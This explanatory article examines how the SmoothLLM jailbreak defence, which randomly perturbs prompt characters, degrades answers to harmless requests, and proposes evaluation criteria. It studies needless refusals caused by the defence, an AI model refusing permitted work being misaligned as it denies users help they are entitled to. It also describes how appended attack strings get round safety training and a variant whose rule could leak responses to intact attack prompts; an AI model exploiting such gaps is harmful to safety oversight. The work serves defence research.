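# Evaluating the quality of language model answers when prompts are randomly perturbed

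## Why prompts are randomly perturbed, and what the user then receives

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text with text. Some defences against the misuse of such models change random characters in every message before the model receives it, so harmless requests also arrive with errors. Evaluating answer quality under random perturbation means measuring how much worse these errors make the replies to harmless requests.

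A prompt is the text a user sends to the model. Before the model processes it, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list, and one wrong letter can change where the cuts fall. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb, and a reply that declines is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an attack on this safety training, using a prompt worded or extended to make the model comply when it should refuse. The attack success rate is the share of these prompts that succeed.

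### Fragile attack strings

One family of attacks appends a string of seemingly meaningless characters to a forbidden request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, tested strings that worked against Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models of 2023. The intact strings succeeded on 98% of the requests with Vicuna and on about half with Llama 2. Changing a small percentage of the characters at random reduced the success rate, often by more than a factor of ten.

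People can still understand text with errors this small. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) gives "tomrow" for "tomorrow" as an example, but warns that such a typo may still disrupt a system that works on tokens. The defence relies on the attack string being much more sensitive to character changes than an ordinary request is. Attacks written in plain prose are less sensitive to these changes, and the defence of Robey and colleagues only about halved the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna and GPT-4.

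### SmoothLLM step by step

That defence, SmoothLLM, is a wrapper around an existing model and needs no retraining. The operator chooses the number of copies of the prompt, N, and the perturbation rate, q, which is the percentage of the prompt's characters that the wrapper selects for change. The wrapper follows five steps for each prompt.

1. The wrapper makes N copies of the clean prompt, meaning the prompt as the user wrote it, and perturbs each copy independently. It replaces scattered characters (swap), adds characters after scattered positions (insert) or replaces one unbroken run (patch).
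2. The model writes a response to each of the N perturbed prompts.
3. A safety classifier, which is a yes-or-no test, marks each response as objectionable or acceptable.
4. The wrapper takes a majority vote. If more than half of the N responses are objectionable, the verdict is "objectionable"; otherwise it is "acceptable".
5. The wrapper picks one response at random from those that agree with the verdict, returns it to the user and discards the rest.

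Nobody can tell in advance whether a prompt contains an attack string, or where, so the first step perturbs every user's whole prompt. The fifth step does not add a refusal, so if most responses are objectionable, the user receives an objectionable one. The defence works only because the model usually declines, as it was trained to, when the attack string is damaged.

Suppose a user sends the harmless 69-character request "Write a short thank-you note to my neighbour for watering the plants." At q = 5%, the wrapper changes three characters in each copy. One copy might read "Write a shor# thank-you note to my neigXbour for wateri4g the plants." Another might read "Write a short thank-you no7e to my neighbour for watering the p;anKs." From the second copy, the model might well write a warm note that never mentions plants. With N = 10, the model writes ten notes, one for each copy. None of the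 notes is objectionable, so a sound safety classifier accepts all ten, the vote is unanimous, and the user receives one of them at random.

### Why more copies do not repair a written answer

SmoothLLM's developers concede on the DebugML blog that perturbing a harmless prompt can lower the quality of the text, because it introduces misspellings. They present perturbing several copies and aggregating the results as the solution. Aggregation does help with the safety decision. An attack string may still work in a single perturbed copy, but a vote over ten copies makes that less likely to decide the outcome.

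The user receives the response to one perturbed prompt, and the other N − 1 responses contribute nothing to its wording. If the classifier gives all N responses to a harmless prompt the same label, a response picked at random from them has the same distribution as the response to a single perturbed prompt. Its expected quality is therefore the same at N = 1 and N = 20, although N = 20 requires twenty times as many queries.

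Voting has a very different effect where the answer is a label. Suppose that 70% of the perturbed copies of a two-option question lead the model to the right option, and that 70% of the perturbed copies of a letter-writing request lead it to a good letter. The binomial distribution then gives these chances of a good outcome:

| Number of copies, N | Right option, by majority vote over the options | Good letter, by random pick |
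|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |
| 21 | 97% | 70% |

Voting over the options helps only where most copies of the prompt lead to the right one. If only 40% do, a vote over eleven copies lowers the chance of a right answer to about 25%.

SmoothLLM takes its basic idea from a setting where every answer is a label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f that assigns an image x to one of a fixed set of classes. From it they build a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f is most likely to give when one adds random noise to the image:

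g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

(Here N(0, σ²I) is the normal distribution, not the number of copies.) The parameter σ sets the strength of the noise. For a neural network nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by classifying many noisy copies and counting the results. They also prove a guarantee. Suppose f gives the leading class with probability at least p_A under the noise, and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then no change to the image of Euclidean length below

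R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the output of g, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Noise reduces accuracy here too. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues labelled 67% of unattacked images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.50 and 44% at σ = 1.00. Using more noisy copies improves the estimate of g but does not make g itself more accurate. However, a classifier outputs only a class, and the label "dog" is the same whether it came from a noisy photograph or a clean one. When a model writes a letter from a garbled request, the garbling can affect the letter's content. Robey and colleagues also note that randomized smoothing predicts one output, while their method serves tasks whose outputs vary in length and need not have a single correct form. SmoothLLM smooths the judgement of whether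 a response is objectionable, but returns the text of a single response unchanged.

The one exception depends on the safety classifier. For some of their experiments, Robey and colleagues used a keyword test that marks a response as objectionable if it contains none of a list of phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Under this test, a helpful reply to a harmless prompt counts as objectionable. The majority vote is then "objectionable", but the user still receives a helpful reply. If a minority of the perturbed copies provoke a needless refusal, the vote excludes those refusals, and a larger N does so more reliably. If a majority provoke one, a larger N makes the refusal more certain. But at high perturbation rates, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the prompt was a jumble of unrelated words. Such a reply often contains no phrase on the list either, so it is grouped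 with the good answers and the random pick can select it. With a classifier that looks for unsafe content, such as the Llama Guard model used in other experiments in the same paper, good answers, needless refusals and complaints about the wording should all pass as acceptable, so the vote does not separate them.

Robey and colleagues found that scores rose with N on PIQA, a test of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, and they attribute the rise to a stronger estimate of the majority vote. A vote between the two options would raise scores in this way. But the vote they define in the paper is on whether each answer is objectionable or acceptable, which would leave the choice among harmless answers to chance. Whichever vote they used, the rise is not evidence that a larger N improves a letter or a summary.

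Robey and colleagues tried to recover the lost quality with a variant of SmoothLLM that returns to the clean prompt. The verdict is "objectionable" only if all N responses are, and after an "acceptable" verdict the wrapper returns the model's response to the prompt as the user wrote it. On a test of instruction following, quality then matched that of the undefended model at every perturbation rate. Taken literally, however, the rule lets an attacker receive the response to the intact attack prompt whenever the attack string fails in the perturbed copies, because the verdict is then "acceptable". Yet the reported attack success rates for the variant are about as low as those of ordinary SmoothLLM. These rates are inconsistent with the description, which is a reason to check the code before relying on the variant.

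### The requirement of non-conservatism

A defence can easily achieve a low attack success rate if the quality of the answers does not matter. Robey and colleagues name two defences that would stop every attack: never return any output, or set q to 100% so that the model receives only noise. Neither would give the user a useful answer. They therefore require "non-conservatism" of a defence, meaning that the defended model can still generate realistic text and does not lose much performance on prompts that nobody has attacked, usually called nominal performance.

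The data used to measure attacks cannot show whether a defence meets this requirement. In research on image classifiers, an attacker can tamper with any picture, so the same pictures can be used to measure both robustness and ordinary accuracy. Attacks on safety training involve only requests that the model should refuse, so the 520 prompts that Robey and colleagues used for many of their attack experiments are all requests of this kind. A model that refused everything, including harmless requests, would get a perfect score on them. Robey and colleagues point out that a set without harmless prompts cannot be used to measure how far SmoothLLM degrades ordinary text, and they call it "somewhat unclear" how one should evaluate nominal performance at all.

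Robey and colleagues instead used four existing benchmarks, three for question answering and one for instruction following. The journal version of *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025) drops the earlier claim to state-of-the-art robustness but still describes the loss in nominal performance as "small, though non-negligible". That description is based on tasks whose answers a program can check, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

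### Errors that users make themselves

Prompts with wrong characters also reach models that have no defence. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, found spelling errors in 9% of the questions that users typed freely. *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts from software code, contained 16,989 apparent spelling errors, excluding capitalised words and words with underscores. Two authors checked 200 of these by hand and judged between 33% and 40% to be real, which extrapolates to a typing error in about one prompt in eight.

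These figures count prompts with at least one error, whereas q counts characters. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) provides a closer comparison. Its 37,370 volunteers copied out text with an uncorrected error rate of 2.3%. If this is a share of characters, it is about the lowest rate at which Robey and colleagues tested answer quality (2%) and less than half the lowest rate in their main attack experiments (5% to 20%). The defense therefore usually adds more errors than a careless typist would leave, on top of the typist's own.

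Typing errors also differ in kind from the changes a smoothing defence makes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program that imitates human slips by hitting a neighbouring key, adding a letter, dropping one, or transposing two letters typed by different hands. For comparison, they made the same four kinds of error without regard to the keyboard. Human judges found about 10 of 15 English sentences natural with the imitated slips and about 5 of 15 with the other errors. The models also performed better with the human-like errors, possibly because their training text contains many similar ones. SmoothLLM draws its replacement characters uniformly from 100 printable characters, including punctuation, which is further from human typing than either version. A model is therefore likely to handle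 a smoothing defence's changes less well than real typing errors at the same rate.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models and found that even the human-like errors lowered performance on every type of task. Performance fell most on tasks that required generating text or reasoning in several steps, and comparatively little on a task that only required identifying the logical relation between two sentences.

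## What random character changes do to a prompt

Robey and colleagues define the swap, insert and patch perturbations in terms of the prompt's length. For a clean prompt of m characters, the wrapper computes M = ⌊qm⌋, which is q% of m rounded down.

- Swap selects M positions at random and replaces the character at each one.
- Insert selects M positions at random and adds a new character after each one, so the prompt grows to m + M characters.
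- Patch selects one unbroken run of M characters, with every starting point equally likely, and replaces the whole run.

SmoothLLM draws replacements from Python's 100 printable characters: 52 letters, 10 digits, 32 punctuation marks and symbols, and 6 whitespace characters such as the space and the line break. About half of the new characters are letters, and one replacement in a hundred restores the original character by chance. Any given space is as likely to be selected as any given letter, so swap can join two words by overwriting the space between them. Because M is rounded down, a prompt of fewer than 20 characters passes through unchanged at q = 5%.

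The harmless request "Write a polite 50-word email to Maya. Do not mention prices." has 60 characters, so M is 3, 6 or 12 at q = 5%, 10% or 20%. Perturbed prompts could look like this:

| Type | q | Perturbed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 5% | `Write a poKite 50-word emai; to Maya. Do not men4ion prices.` |
| Swap | 10% | `WriJe a polite h0-wo+d ema9l to Maya. Do not m?ntion priTes.` |
| Swap | 20% | `WrQte a p=lit3 50-wHrd ema:lzto M5ya. Do nKt me#tioV pr;ce%.` |
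| Insert | 5% | `Write a poliGte 50-word email to Ma7ya. Do not mention pri?ces.` |
| Insert | 10% | `Wri+te a polite 50-woYrd em2ail to Maya.q Do not menti:on prLices.` |
| Insert | 20% | `WNrite a5 pol%ite 5j0-wordT ema?il toC Maya. D=o no8t mentRion pri;cesu.` |
| Patch | 5% | `Write a polite 50-word k?Ril to Maya. Do not mention prices.` |
| Patch | 10% | `WriW;3nQ=olite 50-word email to Maya. Do not mention prices.` |
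| Patch | 20% | `Write a polite 50-word email to Maya. h%7Zu:Kd?4+Xon prices.` |

Implementations differ in small ways that evaluators should record. One public version of the defence, panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm*, uses the same 100 characters, but its insert operation puts each new character before the selected position. It also perturbs only the latest message in a conversation, so the model receives the user's earlier messages intact.

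### How many words each type damages

Under swap, the probability that a character is not selected is 1 − q, so a five-letter word stays intact with a probability of about (1 − q)⁵. The table applies this to a 180-character prompt of 30 five-letter words, each followed by a space or a full stop.

| q | Characters replaced | Chance that a word stays intact under swap | Words damaged by swap, on average | Words touched by a patch |
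|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 77% | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| 10% | 18 | 59% | 12 | 3 or 4 |
| 20% | 36 | 33% | 20 | 6 or 7 |

Insert changes slightly more words than swap, because a character added after the preceding space also becomes part of the word. The chance that a word stays intact is about (1 − q)⁶, or 74%, 53% and 26% for q = 5%, 10% and 20%. However, insert never deletes anything, so a reader who ignores the added characters can recover the whole prompt.

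Swap and patch replace the same number of characters, but patch concentrates them in a few neighbouring words. At q = 10%, patch leaves at least 26 of the 30 words unchanged, and these often make the request clear. This probably explains why scores on PIQA, the test of two-option questions, were higher with patch than with swap in all 16 settings that Robey and colleagues report. With Llama 2 at q = 5% and N = 20, for example, the score was 70.3% with patch and 64.3% with swap.

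Patch does more damage when it lands on the only phrase stating the task or a condition. In the 60-character request at q = 20%, a 12-character patch has 49 possible starting points, and ten overwrite the whole word "not". Patch therefore erases the word in about 20% of draws, where a draw is one randomly perturbed copy of a given prompt. Swap changes at least one letter of "not" in about 49% of draws, but all three in fewer than 1%. The model can probably still read "Do nKt me#tioV pr;ce%" as a prohibition. After the 20% patch in the first table, only "on prices" remains of that sentence, and the model might reasonably write an email about prices.

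The position of a phrase also matters under patch, because a patch can start at many points and still cover a character in the middle of the prompt, but only one starting point covers the first character. In the 180-character prompt at q = 10%, a patch touches the first word in 3% of draws and a word in the middle in 13%. Under swap, the risk is the same at every position. A test set whose prompts all open with the instruction will therefore understate the risk of patch for prompts that put the instruction in the middle.

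### Damage that context cannot repair

The number of damaged words only roughly indicates the harm. In "a poKite 50-word email", the damaged word is almost certainly "polite". In "h0-wo+d", the first digit is gone, and nothing else in the request shows whether the user wanted 50 words or 80. When a digit is replaced, about one time in eleven it becomes a different digit, which leaves a wrong number with no sign of an error. A name can also turn into another name, as when "Maya" becomes "Mara". Format instructions such as "in French" or "as a table" are also hard to restore, because the rest of the prompt makes equal sense without them.

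The number, name and negation in the example ("50", "Maya" and "not") total nine characters. Under swap, the probability that all nine stay unchanged is about (1 − q)⁹, which is 63% at q = 5%, 39% at 10% and 13% at 20%. A word can still be recognizable after a character changes, as "nKt" shows. But the more exact conditions a request contains, the more likely it is to lose something the model cannot infer, even if the prose around the conditions is easy to read.

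Some robustness tests deliberately exclude this kind of damage. Zhao and colleagues kept typing errors out of numbers, whether written as digits or as words such as "three", so that altered values would not distort the results. They also put errors only into the test items, not the task instructions. Both choices suit a study of spelling errors, but a smoothing defence can alter numbers and instructions too, so such a test will probably understate how much the defence worsens answers.

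Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". For each model, they kept only definitions that it had answered correctly. They then used a model of the same size or smaller to find the most important word in each definition and inserted one random letter or digit into it. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size), to 93% for the 9-billion version and to 95% for the 27-billion version. One added character was enough to cause these drops, but a definition of a few words gives a model little context for working out the intended word.

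### From changed characters to unfamiliar tokens

A model receives token numbers, not letters, and a common word usually has its own number. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which is token 66917 in one vocabulary. If the word is split into "un", "bel" and "ievable", it looks identical on a screen, but the model receives tokens 602, 8145 and 179086 instead.

A wrong character causes splits of this kind. In an example from Tsuji and colleagues, a stray "e" turns "young" into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". The model then has to interpret these two fragments as an adjective describing a swan. Tokenizers also split many correctly spelled words, so models routinely join fragments. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes this joining as a core computation that models must perform on nearly every input.

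Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, examined how models recover words when every token is a single character. They gave three models multiple-choice questions split this way, with all the letters correct, and searched the models' internal states for the original tokens. They found between 51% and 97% of them, depending on the model and the test. When they stopped the early layers from combining information among the letters of a word, the models recovered fewer of the original tokens and answered less accurately. Splitting alone lowered accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and by more than 30 for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

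Language models have more trouble with wrong characters than with correct letters in unusual tokens. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested the two problems separately on school mathematics questions in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. When the text was split into single-character tokens, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell only from 94% to 91%. With an invisible control character inserted after every character, accuracy was 43% or 58%, depending on whether the model used its "thinking" mode. With a capital "A" inserted instead, it was 3%. The tokenizer often merged the "A" with its neighbours into wrong tokens, and the extra loss disappeared when the researchers forced the tokenizer to keep all characters separate. SmoothLLM's insert perturbation adds far fewer characters, but about half are letters and can merge in the same way.

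Models also use the surrounding text to repair a word. Tsuji and colleagues identified the 0.5% of neurons (single units inside the network) that responded most strongly to typing errors. Switching these off in the smallest Gemma 2 model lowered accuracy on damaged definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off an equal number of random neurons had almost no effect. Accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than correct spelling. Those in the middle layers appear to draw on the wider context. If so, heavy swapping harms a prompt in two ways, by damaging a word and by damaging the neighbouring words that would help the model repair it.

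A longer prompt does not necessarily help. Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background text before each mathematics question and added the same noise to the whole prompt. With the longest background, accuracy fell from 43% to 5%. Without noise, the background had almost no effect on accuracy.

Splitting a prompt into different tokens can change the answer even when every letter stays the same. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, split identical prompts into different tokens and gave them to OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Some splits led to correct programs or solutions that the model had not produced with the standard split, but on easy problems unusual splits could reduce accuracy. Two perturbed copies of a prompt can therefore produce answers of different quality even if a person can read both easily.

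### Random noise, typing errors and chosen changes

Researchers test models with uniformly random characters, realistic typing errors, and changes chosen to make their answers worse. Results for one type do not carry over to another, because the types differ in which characters appear, where they appear, and how many there are.

A letter on an English keyboard has at most about six neighbouring letters, so a uniform draw from 100 characters replaces a letter with one of its neighbours at most about 6% of the time. Typing errors also cluster in long words and towards the middle or end of a word. Zhao and colleagues built both tendencies into their program, whereas Swap treats all positions alike.

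In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only those that were one edit away from the correct word and had no special characters. They used these for two of their three tasks and simulated keyboard errors for the third. The average loss was between 2.3 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model. But the models only had to classify texts or label names in them, and the errors affected at most about 15% of the words. Swap at q = 5% already damages about 23% of five-letter words, and almost a third of its new characters are punctuation marks or symbols, which the Wikipedia misspellings never contain.

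The same percentage can also refer to different quantities. Zhao and colleagues set the number of errors as a percentage of the number of words, so a 30-word prompt gets 3 wrong keystrokes at 10%. Setting q = 10% replaces 18 characters in the same prompt.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several types of change at equal rates. They had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue passages from Wikipedia, and measured how much each continuation differed from the one for the clean passage (0 means identical, 1 entirely different). With 5% of the characters changed, the difference was 0.54 for random characters and 0.51 for characters from neighbouring keys. At 30%, it was 0.88 and 0.80. Replacing 5% of the tokens, which leaves many more words intact, gave a difference of only 0.18. For this model, the number of damaged words apparently mattered more than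 which wrong characters replaced the originals. However, the measure does not show whether a continuation became worse, and GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions.

Chan and colleagues also tested deliberately chosen changes. At each selected position, they used the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change affects its errors, to find a token that made its predictions much worse. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. At a rate of 5%, GPT-2's output differed by 0.25 with the chosen tokens and 0.18 with the random ones, and the chosen tokens did more damage in all six models tested. A test with chosen changes therefore overstates the damage an ordinary user of a smoothing defence would see, because the defence picks characters without regard to their effect.

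### The incoherency threshold

As q rises, a prompt eventually becomes too garbled for the model to interpret. Robey and colleagues call this point the incoherency threshold. They noticed it because, with four or fewer copies per prompt, the measured attack success rate was sometimes higher at q = 20% than at lower perturbation rates, although more perturbation should have disabled more attacks.

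They attribute this to how the safety classifier counted replies. In their example, a swap perturbation at q = 20% garbled a request for a website that helps users cheat in exams. Llama 2 answered politely, promised to be helpful, and then objected that the statement "does not make sense". The reply gave no help with cheating, but it contained none of the refusal phrases on the keyword list, so the classifier counted it as a successful attack. A majority vote over more perturbed copies usually removes such errors.

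This observation does not establish a 20% threshold for ordinary prompts. The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 95 of which were a meaningless attack string. More than half of the text was therefore nonsense before the wrapper changed anything, and a harmless request of the same length might remain understandable at a higher perturbation rate. The threshold also depends on the model and the type of perturbation. In the experiment of Zhuo and colleagues, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 88.5% of the mathematics questions with an invisible character inserted after every character (q = 100%), compared with 94.4% of the clean questions, although invisible characters are easier to ignore than visible ones.

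Below the threshold, a model may misread the prompt and answer without flagging a problem. Zhuo and colleagues used a model to classify Qwen3-30B's responses to questions with one invisible character inserted after each character. In 22% of the responses, Qwen3-30B first restated the question correctly, and 93% of those answers were right. In 45%, it restated the question with errors or missing information and then solved that version, and 28% of those answers were right.

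## What counts as a normal, useful answer

Robey and colleagues require a defended model to produce realistic text. A clear, accurate answer to a prompt the model has misread meets that requirement but is useless to the person who asked. An evaluation therefore has to state which properties of an answer it measures.

Researchers often give different properties the same name. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three papers that all report "fluency". In one, raters were told only to judge fluency. In another, the term meant grammatical sentences, and in the third it meant text that is both grammatical and logical. A model could improve on one of these and get worse on another. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) found that nearly half of the "fluency" scores in its survey were scores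 for grammar or naturalness. When the name doesn't match the instructions, Belz and colleagues go by the question the raters answered.

### Six properties to rate separately

| Property | What the rater reads | Question for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The answer alone | Is the text grammatical, correctly spelled and easy to read? |
| Fidelity | The clean prompt and the answer | Does the answer deal with the request the user meant, including the right people, things and amounts? |
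| Correctness | The answer and a reliable source or test | Taking the answer's own subject as given, are its statements true, and does any calculation or code work? |
| Obedience to constraints | The clean prompt and the answer | Does the answer meet each stated condition, such as a word limit, a language or a topic to avoid? |
| Completeness | The clean prompt and the answer | Does the answer cover every part of the request in enough detail to use? |
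| No needless refusal | The clean prompt and the answer | Does the model attempt the whole of a harmless request? |

The correctness question is not meant to assess whether the answer is on the right subject. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) defines correctness more broadly for question answering, requiring an answer to address the question and agree with the source material. Under that definition, a model that misread a perturbed prompt would get the same low score as one that understood it but got a fact wrong.

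Refusals also need a precise definition. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates the words that refuse, such as "I can't help with that", from the hedges and explanations that often accompany them. An apology or a warning is not a refusal if the model then does what the user asked. A refusal is needless if the request was harmless, such as "Tell me how to kill a Python process", an example from *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

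Raters can count false statements, broken constraints and refusals, and the best possible count is zero. Fluency has no identifiable maximum, so raters have to score it on a scale or compare two answers. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting rating studies, includes a question about which of these two kinds of quality a study assesses.

Averaging the six scores would let good grammar make up for a missed request. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) suggests rating properties in a fixed order and stopping when an answer fails one. For perturbed prompts, refusal and fidelity should come first. Stopping early saves time but leaves no record of how fluent the failed answers were. This matters because a user is less likely to notice a failure in fluent text.

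A defence can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged and still make it refuse more prompts. Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested SmoothLLM on seven models in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*. With Llama 3, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 66% without the defence and 65% with it, but refusals of prompts that only sound harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito", rose from 19% to 36%. Half of those prompts are labelled "controversial" rather than "harmless", so some of the refusals may be defensible. The model would also refuse ordinary requests less often than these prompts.

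The accuracy score in the same study measured format as well as correctness, because it counted any answer in the wrong format as wrong. Mistral-v0.2 scored 18%, while a version with extra safety training scored 50%. Mai and colleagues attribute the gain to better use of the requested format rather than better knowledge.

Separate scores for different qualities may not measure those qualities separately. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity. When the prompts imitated second-language English and contained many typing errors, all four scores fell by almost the same amount, between 0.745 and 0.770 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the errors impair the answering model's understanding of the prompt, which lowers every aspect of quality. Alternatively,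 all four scores may reflect the rating model's overall assessment of each answer. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a review of 3,334 papers, found that model judges agree with people on overall quality but much less on specific properties such as fluency.

### Hard cases

All the prompts and answers in this table are invented. The changes are swaps at q = 5%.

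| Case | Clean prompt | Perturbed prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent answer to a different question | How do I keep slugs off my lettuce? | `How do I keep slugs oVf my lettuce?` | A guide to keeping pet slugs and feeding them lettuce |
| Request for clarification | Convert 350 °F to Celsius. | `Convert 3k0 °F to Celsius.` | "Which temperature do you mean?" |
| Good answer after a remark on the text | List three uses for old newspapers. | `List thr%e uses for old newspapers.` | "There seems to be a typo in your message, but here are three uses", then a good list |
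| Noise copied into code | Write a Python line that sets total_price to 0. | `Write a PytXon line that sets total_pri9e to 0.` | `total_pri9e = 0` |
| Refusal caused by noise | How do I kill the weeds on my drive? | `How do I kill the #eeds on my drive?` | "I can't help with harming anyone." |
| Different answer, just as good | Suggest a vegetarian dinner for two. | `Suggest a vege4arian dinner for two.` | A chickpea curry; the clean prompt had produced a mushroom risotto |

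The slug guide may be fluent, accurate and thorough, and a rater who saw only the answer would give it high marks. But it fails on fidelity and is useless to the gardener.

The question about the temperature is sensible because the middle digit is missing, but it leaves the request unanswered. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) labels refusals, clarifying questions and answers separately, and counts a response that both guesses and asks as an answer. Responses to perturbed prompts need the same labels, because a clarifying question requires one more message from the user, while a refusal may end the attempt.

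Responses to unperturbed prompts also sometimes contain clarifying questions. *Generation Space Size* (2025) collected ten responses to each of 871 prompts. At least one response contained a clarifying question for 124 prompts with a small Llama model and for 382 with Qwen3-8B. Clarifying questions are therefore evidence that a perturbation made answers worse only if they are more frequent than with unperturbed prompts.

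The newspaper answer deserves full marks for its content, and the rater should record the opening remark separately. The remark will puzzle a user who made no typo, and it breaks a constraint if the user asked for only the list. Mai and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it opens with an apology or refusal and then complies, because the opening makes the response harder to use. Applying that rule here would count a good answer as a failure.

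The line of Python runs without an error, but it fails on fidelity because the user's program stores the price under another name. The rater can find the mistake only by checking the clean prompt, and the user may not find it until the program gives a wrong total. A misspelled name in a birthday greeting is the same kind of failure, although the user will probably notice it sooner.

The refusal to discuss weeds is needless, but one refusal does not prove that the noise caused it. Even with no defence, Llama 2 refused 46% of the harmful-sounding prompts in the study by Mai and colleagues, so the evaluator should compare how often the model refuses the clean prompt with how often it refuses the perturbed copies. If the model replies that the text makes no sense, it has failed to understand the prompt, and raters should not record the reply as a safety refusal.

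The curry loses no marks on any of the six properties, even though it shares almost no words with the risotto.

### Sameness and quality

A perturbed prompt can change an answer without lowering its quality. The number of words two answers share is easy to compute, but an open-ended task has many good answers with few words in common.

Answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. If the draw makes the first ingredient "chickpeas" instead of "mushrooms", the probabilities for all the following words change, so two runs can end in different recipes. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 throughout, so many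 answers would have differed between their conditions even without any effect from the typing errors.

A sameness score needs a baseline, the similarity between two answers to the same clean prompt. Suppose two such answers share 40% of their words on average, while an answer to the clean prompt and an answer to a perturbed copy share 35%. The perturbation then accounts for only 5 of the 65 percentage points by which the clean and perturbed answers differ.

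Sameness also doesn't show whether a change improved the answer. An unchanged answer may be wrong both times. Jain and colleagues found, using unusual token splits, that a changed input sometimes leads to a correct solution that the standard input did not produce.

Some measures of quality discard such improvements. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, studied machine translation and scored each translation by its similarity to a reference translation. If s is the score for the clean sentence and s′ the score for the perturbed one, the relative loss is

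d = (s − s′) / s, or 0 if s′ is higher than s.

Setting gains to zero keeps d between 0 and 1, but with randomly sampled answers it can produce a loss where none exists. Suppose raters give every answer either 8 or 6 out of 10, with equal chance, for clean and perturbed prompts alike. In a quarter of the pairs, the clean prompt's answer scores 8 and the perturbed prompt's answer scores 6, so d is 0.25. In all other pairs d is 0. The average loss is about 6%, although the perturbation had no effect. Averaging the scores for each condition before subtracting gives the correct loss of zero.

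### Two standards of comparison

An evaluator can judge whether an answer satisfies the clean prompt, which measures its usefulness to the user, or whether it is reasonable given the perturbed text the model received, which measures the model's competence.

In another invented case, a user writes "Suggest a name for my new boat." and the wrapper happens to change "boat" to "goat". The model suggests Clover and Biscuit. This answer fails the usefulness standard because the user wanted a name for a boat, but it meets the competence standard because nothing in the text pointed to a mistake. If the model had suggested "Sea Breeze", the answer would have met the usefulness standard and failed the competence standard.

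The usefulness standard measures what the user gets, and it applies the same test at every perturbation rate and to the undefended model. However, it penalises the model for missing information that no reader could have recovered, and it rewards lucky guesses. A model that correctly guesses 350 from "3k0" scores higher than one that asks what the number was, although the guess could have been wrong without the user noticing.

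Michel and colleagues argue that the evaluation should account for damage to the input. If a perturbation turns "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly", the translation should change, and that change doesn't reveal a fault in the model. They therefore also score how much of the input's meaning survives, from 0 to 1, and add this score to d. A sum above 1 means that the output lost more than the input did. If 80% of a prompt's meaning survives and the answer loses half its quality, the sum is 1.3, which suggests that the model is at fault. If only 30% survives, the sum is 0.8, and the damage to the prompt can explain the loss.

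This calculation depends on a good measure of meaning. Among the automatic measures that Michel and colleagues compared, the one closest to human judgement counts shared sequences of characters. It would score the boat and goat prompts as nearly identical, so the calculation would attribute a change in the answer to the model. A person using the study's six-level scale could instead choose "Some key information is different".

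The main weakness of the competence standard is that it becomes easier to satisfy as the prompt gets worse. Beyond the incoherency threshold, "Please rephrase your question" is a reasonable reply, so a defence that completely garbled every prompt could get full marks without helping anyone. Raters may also disagree about what a damaged sentence means. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* notes that human evaluations have generally assumed good inputs, and proposes that evaluators rate the inputs as well as the outputs.

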